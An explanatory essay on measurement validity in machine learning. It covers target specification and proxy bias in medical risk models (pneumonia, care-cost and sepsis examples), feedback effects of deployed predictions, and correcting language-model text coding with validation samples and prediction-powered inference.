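With *ε* = 0.05, the family and exercise scores disagree about the 25 people like Maria, whose family score is 0.3 and exercise score is 0.1. The observed rate for this group is 0.12, so the procedure lowers their family score to 0.12, which reduces the family score's Brier score by 0.25 × 0.18² ≈ 0.008. The scores also disagree about the 25 people with no family history who don't exercise. Their observed rate is also 0.12, so the procedure lowers their exercise score from 0.3 to 0.12. The two scores now differ by at most 0.02, so the procedure stops.

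But both scores still give 0.3 to people with a family history who don't exercise, 48% of whom fell ill. The procedure never examined this group because the scores agreed about it. Roth and colleagues state that they guarantee only that the scores agree, not that they are correct. The corrections always reduce the error, though, and a third model that gave this group a higher risk would expose the mistake.

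They conclude that if two people accept the same data but have equally accurate models that disagree substantially, at least one of the models can be improved. This seems to conflict with the many equally good models that D'Amour and colleagues trained. Roth and colleagues explain that researchers usually search for the best model of a fixed type, such as a neural network of a certain design, but a reconciled model need not be of that type. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) shows that, for several common training methods, researchers can make the average squared difference between two independently trained models as small as they like by adjusting a setting of the method.

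Some people will still get conflicting predictions. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% for whom two reconciled models disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favors the person, which is practical because there are few such cases. Reducing their number takes a lot of data, growing roughly as 1/(*α*³*ε*²), so halving their share, *α*, takes about eight times as much. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* likewise argues that statistical methods can minimize the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for one individual.

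The two sides also have to agree on whose outcomes to count. The owners of a model for Rome and a model for Leuven can't reconcile them until they decide which hospital's patients the score is about. The procedure also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If doctors had missed half the illnesses in a population, two models could agree about every patient and be calibrated against the records, yet give risks half as high as they should be.

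## What if the label is not the quantity people care about?

A model learns any mistakes in its labels, but it can mislead people even when every label is correct. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The labels were recorded deaths, which hospitals rarely get wrong.

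The most accurate model was a neural network, a large formula made of many simple connected calculations. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a logit model. The *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

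Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They decided not to use the network on patients because they knew how to correct for asthma but couldn't tell what else needed correcting.

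An example with invented numbers shows why more accurate predictions would not have helped. Suppose a hospital has records of three groups of pneumonia patients:

| Patients | Care they received | Deaths on record | Deaths if all had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | intensive care | 50 | 250 |
| 1,000 over 75 | ordinary ward | 120 | 180 |
| 1,000 others | treatment at home | 60 | 60 |

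A model that predicted the recorded death rates exactly would give these groups risks of 5%, 12% and 6%. If the hospital had room for 2,000 such patients and admitted those with the highest predicted risk, it would send the asthmatics home, where 250 would die instead of 50. Admitting the third group in their place could save 60 lives at most.

Even a model that predicted every recorded death, with an AUC of 1, would label 950 of the asthmatics as survivors, including about 200 who survived only because of intensive care.

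### What the doctors wanted to know

Tal calls the usual way of judging such models the *label-matching conception* of accuracy. Under this conception, a model's accuracy is how often its outputs match the labels in a reliable, representative dataset. But doctors deciding whom to admit want to know how patients would do if all of them received the same care, rather than who will die given the care that hospitals normally provide. Their question is *counterfactual*, meaning that it is about a situation that didn't occur.

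*Target specification bias* is the systematic difference between the target variable as decision makers define it and the variable the labels are meant to record. In the example, the target is death at home and the label is death under whatever care the patient got. For asthmatics, the death rate is 5% under the label and 25% under the target, so the bias is −20 percentage points.

Tal thinks the problem is common in medicine because a patient's characteristics nearly always affect the care they get. Doctors treat people differently according to their age, symptoms and medical history. Some patients refuse treatment, and some have worse access to it. A model that accurately predicts patients' outcomes therefore has to reflect these differences in care.

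A diagnosis used as a label can also differ from the quantity people care about. Models that screen photographs for skin cancer often use biopsy results as labels. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so their early cancers may be missing from the data even if every biopsy result is right. A doctor wants to know what a timely and equally reliable examination would find.

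According to Tal, the objection that machine learning is only supposed to find patterns in the actual world confuses the labels with what people want to predict. The objection does defend the developers, who may have solved the problem they set themselves, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads "risk of death: 5%" and sends an asthmatic home.

### From the target to the database

Tal describes a chain of stand-ins between the target variable and the data, with a different error at each link. For the pneumonia model, it looks like this:

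| Stage | Pneumonia example | Error in moving to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | whether the patient would die if all patients received the same care | |
| Intended label | whether the patient died | target specification bias |
| Actual label | whether the hospital found that the patient died | label bias |
| Recorded data | what the database contains | data acquisition error |

Label bias would arise if some patients died after leaving the hospital and it never heard about their deaths. Tal also counts an unrepresentative sample as a source of label bias. A clerk who typed "survived" for a patient who died would cause a data acquisition error.

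Better follow-up and more careful typing would correct these mistakes, but would only make the labels a better record of who died. Collecting more data from the same hospital doesn't help either. With 1,000 asthmatics, the standard uncertainty of a 5% death rate is about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.07. The estimate gets closer to 5%, but the figure the doctors need is 25%. This systematic error, like that of the bathroom scale that read 1.6 kilograms low, persists because the hospital keeps sending asthmatics to intensive care.

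A measurement can rely on a chain of stand-ins if the relationships between them are understood. The kilogram is defined using the Planck constant, but manufacturers calibrate kitchen scales with metal weights. The scales work because metrologists know how those weights relate to the definition. Tal objects that developers of medical models usually haven't studied how their labels relate to their target.

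### What atomic clocks have to do with it

The definition of the second also assumes an undisturbed caesium atom. No real atom is undisturbed, so clock operators correct for the difference. Tal wants developers to treat recorded deaths like the output of an imperfect clock, which needs correcting.

Tal draws four lessons from the comparison. Labels operationalize a target variable and satisfy its definition only approximately. Target specification bias is distinct from label bias and data acquisition error, so developers have to look for it separately. It makes decisions less fair as well as less accurate. Reducing it takes knowledge of the field, because someone has to say what should be held equal and then investigate how the actual situation differs.

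The pneumonia case supports the last of these. A statistician with no medical training could have taken the asthma rule for a discovery. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 of the project's patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended investigating before changing the model. The data alone couldn't distinguish patients saved by treatment from those who were never in much danger.

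### Do accuracy and fairness conflict?

Machine-learning researchers often say that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. If a model already matches the labels as closely as possible, any change made for fairness can only worsen the match.

Tal argues that this trade-off can disappear when people measure accuracy against the target. Suppose the hospital raises the predicted risk for asthmatics from 5% to 25%. The model's average squared error for this group rises from about 0.05 to 0.09 when measured against recorded deaths, but falls from about 0.23 to 0.19 when measured against what would happen at home. The correction also gives asthmatics the priority they need, so the model becomes fairer as well as more accurate.

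This works because the unfairness came from the gap between label and target. Other demands for fairness can still conflict with accuracy. Suppose members of one group really are twice as likely to need a hospital bed, and a rule requires the hospital to admit both groups at the same rate. The hospital then has to pass over some patients with greater need.

Tal proposes including fairness criteria in the definition of the target, so that accuracy and fairness could not conflict. But people who disagree about fairness would then disagree about the target instead. Tal accepts that different conceptions of fairness may conflict, so the claim is best read as a warning that some apparent trade-offs between accuracy and fairness come from measuring accuracy against the wrong quantity.

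### When cost stands in for illness

In the pneumonia case, the label and the target were both deaths. Tal uses the term *proxy bias* only when the label and the target are different kinds of thing, such as the cost of care and the severity of an illness.

The best-known example is a widely used commercial algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

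The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

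The algorithm predicted future health care costs, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Healthcare Dive gives the average difference as $1,801 a year. Comparing total spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients in the study were sicker, with 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, and so cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540. Even equal spending didn't indicate equal need. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of the spending on Black patients went to things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

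Unlike the pneumonia researchers, the developers could remove much of the bias by choosing a better label. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining the algorithm with data on patients' health reduced the bias by 84%.

Some target specification bias would probably remain, because medical records list only the conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. The programs are also meant to help the people who would benefit most from them, who aren't necessarily the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding those people is a difficult causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

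### A warning that comes after the doctor's

The label can also differ from the target because of when a prediction is made. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Hospitals want the model to find patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed yet.

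In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated its AUC three times, each time removing more of the later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
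| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the formal criteria. The sepsis model could use these orders as inputs, so part of its apparent skill came from the doctors' suspicions. Without the orders, it did no better than chance. About 5% of its alerts were right, the same rate as choosing patients at random.

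The model also had less data early in a stay, when the typical record of a sepsis patient contained 22 orders instead of 79. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign of suspicion. Much of the Epic model's drop therefore reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis early, although it was larger than the simple model's drop.

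Epic's labels may have contributed. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notes that the developer defined sepsis by treatment and care, whereas an earlier Michigan study used diagnostic criteria. A model trained to predict when doctors will treat sepsis can do well by relying on signs that treatment is about to start. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes Tjandra's conclusion that strong performance after doctors suspect sepsis "does not align with what would aid clinicians in practice."

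### How developers choose a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they had chosen what their models should predict. Textbooks on measurement recommend defining the construct first and then collecting suitable data. These data scientists mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough. (*Bricolage* is French for making do with whatever is at hand.)

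They weighed the validity of a target against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it would require, and whether it would work elsewhere. Several had firm cutoffs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. They were more flexible about validity, perhaps because no single number summarizes it.

In one project, a data scientist wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. Heart disease was hard to predict, so they switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney tests closely related to the new outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had predicted anything. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more if the model were being used in a clinic.

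Data scientists also combined variables. One team wanted to predict students' "work ethic" and defined it as the gap between their school grades and the grades expected from their test scores. Students who scored low on this measure were later more willing to copy homework, which is some evidence that the measure is valid. But the gap could also reflect lenient teachers or anxiety during tests.

One participant worked on a model to detect celiac disease, a reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results well, but the participant abandoned the project after realizing that the training data covered only patients whom doctors had tested because they already seemed ill, while the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. Measuring accuracy on the tested patients could not have revealed this problem.

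Guerdan and colleagues found that the data scientists they studied did ask, though informally, whether their reference values were valid. Mussgnug had argued that developers who treat measurement as prediction stop asking this. The study's sample was small and came from the researchers' professional networks, so data scientists in general may think about validity less than the participants did.

### Equal in what respect?

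Tal's proposal requires someone to specify what "all other things being equal" means. In the pneumonia case, the hospital could compare patients' risks if they were all at home, all on an ordinary ward or all in intensive care, and the ranking of patients might differ between these settings. Tal also allows the hospital to compare how much each patient would gain from admission.

Suppose the hospital also treats very frail patients, 40% of whom would die at home and 38% on a ward. They have the highest risk at home, ahead of the asthmatics at 25% and the over-75s at 18%, but they benefit least from hospital care, which saves 20 of every 100 asthmatics, 6 of every 100 people over 75, and 2 of every 100 frail patients. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should rank patients by this benefit rather than by risk at home, so assuming equal care for all patients doesn't by itself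 determine the right target.

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes another complication, which the project's doctors suggested. People with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and so get to a hospital sooner. It's unclear whether the comparison should also hold constant how soon patients arrive. A doctor treating a patient who came early needs the risk for people who came early. A health official planning a campaign to get people to hospital sooner would want to know how much of the asthmatics' advantage came from arriving early.

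Some users don't want a counterfactual. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the original pneumonia model is correct for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer pays for what happens under the care patients actually get, so the low risk the model predicts for asthmatics is right for that use.

Tal recognizes that patients, doctors, insurers and officials may specify the same target differently, and recommends consulting all of them. But consultation may not produce agreement. Metrologists have an international conference that can vote on the definition of the second, but no comparable body decides what "risk" means in a hospital. A more modest remedy is to state the assumed treatment in the score's name. "Risk of death within 30 days if treated at home" and "risk of death within 30 days under usual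 care" are different measurands, and a hospital can report both.

A quantity can be clearly defined and still be impossible to estimate from the available records. If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, the records contain no information about how many would have died at home. Suppose instead that doctors sent 100 of the 1,000 asthmatics home and 8 of those 100 died. Using 8% as the risk for all asthmatics assumes those 100 resembled the other 900 in everything that affects survival. Doctors probably sent home the ones who looked healthiest, so 8% is probably too low. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as temperature and blood oxygen, but the records can't show whether the doctors also reacted to something nobody wrote down.

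The parallel with clocks is weakest here. Clock operators can change the density of the caesium cloud and measure the effect. A hospital could learn asthmatics' average risk at home by choosing at random which of them to send home, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing care in this way is usually unethical. Comparing hospitals with different admission policies would help if their patients were otherwise alike, but the data can't fully test that assumption either.

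So without an experiment, developers can estimate the counterfactual risk only by making causal assumptions that they can't test. But doctors already had good reason to consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they knew the direction of the error, but not its size. Even an estimate as imprecise as "somewhere between 10% and 40% at home" would keep asthmatics out of the low-risk group. Tal asks for such margins of error, and says that methods for reporting them are at an early stage in machine learning.

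### When predictions change the outcomes

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions affect who gets treated, and therefore the outcomes that later serve as labels. Suppose the hospital corrects its pneumonia model to give asthmatics a 25% risk of death. The hospital then sends them to intensive care, and 5% die. Anyone who checks the model against the new records will find that it overestimates their risk fivefold. If the developers retrain the model on those records, asthma will again appear to protect people.

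A harmful model can look good for the same reason. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most from it.

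Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are the same size:

| Tumor | Alive after 6 months, before the model | Alive after 6 months, with the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% (treated) | 25% (untreated) |

The new policy causes 15 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to about 0.68, because the groups' outcomes now differ more. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

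Checking probability calibration would reveal a change here, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 25% survived. But good calibration doesn't show success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. Their proof covers a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. The reasoning applies more widely, because a model that helps patients avoid the outcomes it predicts will make those predictions wrong.

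They recommend a randomized trial that gives only some doctors access to the model and compares how the two groups' patients do. This tests whether using the model helps, without withholding intensive care from asthmatics at random. Hospitals often use weaker designs. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a study of Epic's sepsis model, compares deaths and antibiotic use in one health system before and after the model came into use in August 2024. With this design, researchers can mistake the effect of a new antibiotic policy or a mild flu season for the effect of the model.

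## How can researchers check and correct measurements made by a model?

A researcher who doubts a model's label for a newspaper article can check it by reading the article, whereas a hospital can't find out how an asthmatic in intensive care would have done at home. But researchers usually can't read all 10,000 articles in the archive, which is why they use a model.

Social scientists now use language models for much of the work of sorting texts into categories, such as hostile to immigrants or not, and treat these *codes* as data. Economists do the same with satellite images of forests and fields. Wang and Sharma (2026), in *AI-Assisted Economic Measurement from Survey Instruments*, had a language model sort the questions in a pension survey by what they measure. They kept the model's categories only if these helped predict the choices of people whose answers they had set aside.

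Many researchers skip such checks. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on using language models to code texts, that is, to sort them into categories. Of the 85 papers that recommended using the models this way, 48 ignored validation.

### Errors that depend on the thing studied

Suppose a fifth of the articles in each of two newspapers are hostile. A model catches 80% of the hostile articles in both. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless articles in the broadsheet and 15% in the tabloid, where dramatic language misleads it. The shares it reports are

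broadsheet: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

tabloid: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.28

The model labels 88% of the articles correctly, but a researcher who trusted it would report a gap of 8 percentage points between two equally hostile newspapers. With 10,000 articles from each, the gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

Errors that occur at the same rate in both newspapers do less damage, but they shrink real differences. If the model flagged 80% of harmful articles and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones in both newspapers, a true gap of 10 points would appear as (0.80 − 0.10) × 10 = 7 points.

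### How often conclusions change

Baumann and colleagues counted how often such errors change a conclusion. They took 37 coding tasks that already had human codes and wrote 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human codes, then again with codes from 18 language models, using several wordings of the instructions. They treated a conclusion as wrong if the model's codes produced a statistically significant difference that the human codes didn't, missed one that the human codes produced, or reversed its direction.

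The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human codes, so always answering "no difference" would also be wrong 50% of the time.

No wording of the instructions was reliably best, and wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. But a dishonest researcher could try many combinations of model and wording and publish the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human codes, at least one combination produced a significant difference.

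The 31% partly reflects the strict cutoff for significance. A result that is barely significant with human codes and just misses significance with machine codes counts as changed, even if the two estimates are nearly equal. Close to the cutoff, the error rate approached 70%. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old, and the study found fewer wrong conclusions with more capable models.

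In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) used models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to code the tone of speeches about immigration in the US Congress. The size and statistical significance of the estimated gap in tone between the parties changed with the model and the instructions.

### Why not ask several models?

If three models made unrelated errors, researchers could work out the share of hostile articles without any human codes. Three yes-or-no codes can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent values, which is also the number of unknowns: the true share, plus each model's rate of catching hostile articles and its rate of wrongly flagging harmless ones.

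But models' errors are correlated. Dell and Rambachan cite a comparison of 71 models on benchmark questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models tended to share more errors. In the immigration speeches, codes from the same model with different instructions were also far more closely correlated than they would be if their errors were independent. Agreement between methods that share errors is weak evidence that they are accurate, as it was for the speed of light in 1941.

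The test on the speeches treats the human codes as correct. If a human coder made a mistake and two models both got the speech right, the test would count their answers as a shared error. The human coders' mistakes may therefore explain part of the relationship.

### Correcting with a validation sample

The usual remedy is a *validation sample*, a random selection of texts that researchers also code by a method they trust:

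1. The model codes all the texts.
2. Trained readers code a random subset of them, without seeing the model's codes.
3. The researchers calculate the model's average error on that subset.
4. They subtract this error from the model's average for all the texts.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for averages, medians and regressions. For an average, the estimate is

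(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y* − *f*(*X*))

*X̃* is a text in the large collection, *N* is the number of texts in that collection, and *f*(*X̃*) is the model's code, 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless. The first term is the share of these texts that the model codes as hostile. *X* is one of the *n* checked texts, and *Y* is the readers' code for it. The second term is the average of the readers' code minus the model's code, which is negative if the model codes too many texts as hostile.

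Suppose the model calls 30% of 10,000 articles hostile. On 200 checked articles, the model's share is 31% and the readers' share is 24%. The corrected estimate is

0.30 + (0.24 − 0.31) = 0.23

The same sum can be written as 0.24 + (0.30 − 0.31), which starts from the readers' 0.24. The model flags slightly more of the 200 articles than of the whole collection. This suggests that the sample contains slightly too many hostile articles, so the estimate moves down by 0.01.

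The correction works even if the model is inaccurate. Because the readers' sample is random, the model's average is the same in the sample as in the collection, apart from chance differences. The two averages cancel, leaving an estimate of what the readers would have found in the whole collection.

Researchers who compare groups need to correct the model's error separately for each group. In the newspaper example, the model's average error is zero for the broadsheet and 8 points for the tabloid. If researchers pooled the two papers, they would subtract 4 points from both and leave the false gap unchanged.

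### What decides the margin of error

The 95% margin on either side of the estimate is

1.96 × √(*σ*²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + *σ*²(*f*)/*N*)

where *σ*²(*f* − *Y*) is the variance of the model's errors and *σ*²(*f*) is the variance of its codes. (The formula treats the checked articles as separate from the 10,000, which makes almost no difference here.) Suppose the readers and the model disagree about 22 of the 200 articles, with 18 called hostile only by the model and 4 only by the readers. The results are:

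| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 articles | 0.30 | ±0.009 |
| Readers alone, 200 articles | 0.24 | ±0.059 |
| Both combined | 0.23 | ±0.046 |

The model alone has the smallest margin because the calculation leaves out systematic error. To match the combined margin, the readers would have had to code about 334 articles themselves. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 checked articles, so having the model code another million articles would reduce the margin only to 0.045.

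Now suppose the readers and a worse model disagree about 46 of the 200 articles, 30 in one direction and 16 in the other. The estimate is the same, but the margin grows to 0.066, so the researchers would do better to ignore the model. This model agrees with the readers 77% of the time, but calling every article harmless would achieve 76%.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by giving the model's codes a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With the best weight, about 0.4, the worse model gives a margin of 0.053, slightly smaller than the margin from the readers alone. For the better model, a weight of about 0.67 reduces the margin from 0.046 to 0.040.

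How much the machine codes add depends on their correlation *ρ* with the readers' codes. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, give a formula for the number of hand-coded texts that the combination is worth. When the checked texts are a small part of the collection, it is roughly

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

The better model's correlation is about 0.74, which makes 200 checked articles worth about 440. At a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only about 220.

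Savings on real data vary too. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and needed 189 hand-labeled images instead of 449. They needed 21 checked parcels of land instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest, but still needed 764 labels instead of 900 for a question about gene activity in yeast. In all of their examples, treating the model's output as the truth gave an interval that missed the right answer. In *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, Duan and Pelger (2026) used a related method to study news sentiment and stock returns. Their interval was about half as long as with human codes alone, which would normally take about four times as many human codes to achieve.

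Baumann and colleagues report that the corrections they tried brought false positives down to the level a valid test allows, but increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because a valid interval based on a few checked texts is wide, and a test can easily miss a small difference.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for deciding in advance how many texts to check. In the example with 22 disagreements, the original method would need about 490 checked articles for a margin of 0.03, compared with about 780 using the readers alone.

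### Older work on measurement error

Survey statisticians have long known the formula for the mean as the *difference estimator*. In 2026 lectures for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Dell and Rambachan trace validation samples in economics back to work such as a 1991 study by John Bound and Alan Krueger, who compared the earnings people reported in a survey with payroll-tax records.

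Dell and Rambachan also treat the problem as one of missing data, following the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Every article has a code that the readers would give it, but most of these codes are missing. In this view, articles don't all need the same chance of being checked, as long as researchers know each article's chance and weight its error by one divided by that chance.

For example, if hostile articles are rare, readers could check half of the articles that mention immigration and one in 50 of the others. Each error they find in the first group then counts as two, and each error in the second counts as 50. But researchers often have readers check only texts that contain certain keywords. The other texts then have no chance of being checked, so weighting can't account for the model's errors on them.

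The checked texts must also be new to the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if researchers train a model on the same cases they use for the correction, its errors look too small and the interval is too narrow. Trying many instructions on the 200 articles and keeping the best could have a similar effect.

### When the checked sample comes from elsewhere

Economists who work with satellite images often have trusted measurements only from a different region or year than the one they are studying. A model's predictions can be much less accurate there. Dell and Rambachan cite a study of 115 social and environmental variables in which the typical share of variation explained fell from 44% to 22% when the test areas were farther from the training areas.

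Without a local sample, researchers have to assume that something stays the same between places. Suppose inspectors visit region A, where farmers have burned half the fields. A satellite program flags 80% of the burned fields there and 10% of the unburned ones. In region B, which nobody has visited, it flags 24% of all fields.

One assumption is that the program catches burned fields and wrongly flags unburned ones at the same rates in both regions. The burned share in B is then

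(0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The other assumption is that a flag means the same thing in both regions. In A, 89% of flagged fields and 18% of unflagged fields were burned, so the estimate for B is

0.24 × 0.89 + 0.76 × 0.18 ≈ 0.35

The second estimate is closer to A's 50%, just as the wealth predictions shrank toward the average. Both assumptions can be true only if the two regions have the same share of burned fields or the program makes no mistakes.

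Dell and Rambachan recommend the first assumption when the outcome produces the signal, as when burning a field changes how it reflects light. They recommend the second when the signal merely helps predict the outcome, and their example is using phone records to predict poverty. This example is less clear than the burned fields, since poverty probably also affects how people use their phones.

In *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, Christensen and Hansen (2026) point out that economists usually lack extensive validation data, and describe corrections that don't need them. Such methods rely on assumptions about how the errors arise instead of checked cases, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

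### What the readers get wrong

The corrected share of 0.23 estimates what the readers would have said about all 10,000 articles. If they mistake sarcasm for hostility, the estimate includes the same mistake, and having them check more articles makes the estimate more precise without removing the mistake. Despite its name, a validation sample doesn't establish construct validity, which here means that the readers' codes capture hostility.

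Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, address why researchers should trust people over a capable model. They say that validation favors explicit criteria, such as a written definition of hostility with rules for difficult cases, over a model's learned rules, which nobody can read. In their view, it doesn't favor people as such. But nobody can read the rules in a human coder's head either, so their argument supports writing good definitions more strongly than it supports having people apply them.

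Their practical advice is sounder. Researchers who had to code a whole archive by hand often settled for a cheap procedure. If only a few hundred texts need trusted codes, they can afford to have experts write a careful definition, apply it and discuss their disagreements.

### Stating the uncertainty of a single output

Researchers can use a validation sample to correct an average, but it doesn't show which articles the model got wrong. A doctor using a model to read one patient's heart signal needs to know how far to trust that particular output. National metrology institutes have been working on this problem.

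*Uncertainty evaluation for machine learning* (2021), by Thompson, Jagan and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, tests three ways of attaching an uncertainty to a model's numerical output. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a spread with each prediction, typically a wider one far from the training data. *Monte Carlo dropout* involves running a neural network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. A *deep ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates the uncertainty. The paper lists requirements for use in metrology, compares the methods with them, and describes several open problems.

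Later work combined different kinds of uncertainty. *Analytical results for combined data and model uncertainty for machine learning regression* (Thompson, 2025) splits the variance of an output into a part from the data and a part from the model.

The GUM, the metrologists' guide to uncertainty, can in principle cover models that output numbers, but it gives little guidance on classifiers, whose outputs don't count as measurements under the official vocabulary. The share of hostile articles is still a quantity, so people can measure it. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose a way to evaluate uncertainty for classifiers. They list five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model, its fitted parameters, and errors in the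 new input.

Bilson and colleagues' main proposal is to report a probability for every class instead of only the most likely one. Suppose a classifier with six classes gives the top one a probability of 0.5. The other five could have 0.1 each, or one could have 0.46 and the other four 0.01 each. In the second case, only two classes are plausible. *Entropy*, which they scale to run from 0 for certainty to 1 for equal probabilities, is 0.84 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

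The full list is also useful in later calculations. Suppose a plot of land has a 70% chance of being forest, which stores 100 tons of carbon, and a 30% chance of being grassland, which stores 10. The expected amount is 73 tons, with a standard uncertainty of about 41 tons from the classification alone. Recording the plot simply as forest would give 100 tons and omit this uncertainty.

Bilson and colleagues tried the approach on satellite images of part of Scotland. A classifier trained on data from 2020 got 1.2% of its test plots wrong in that year and 5.7% in 2021. Its stated uncertainty also rose in 2021, as it should have. But the labels came from maps made by another machine-learning classifier, and the team kept only plots where that classifier was more than 95% confident. The error rates therefore measure how often one model disagreed with another on land that is easy to classify.

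In medicine, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on pulse signals from wearable sensors. QUMPHY, a European metrology project on such signals, concludes in its slides that current methods don't account for what doctors need. The stated uncertainties should be right for particular kinds of case as well as on average, vary with the difficulty of the case, and be reliable when a decision is based on only a few readings.

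NPL's five sources include mistakes in the labels but not target specification bias. The pneumonia model's uncertainty for asthmatics could therefore be small and well justified, while its predictions could still mislead a doctor who wanted to know their risk at home.
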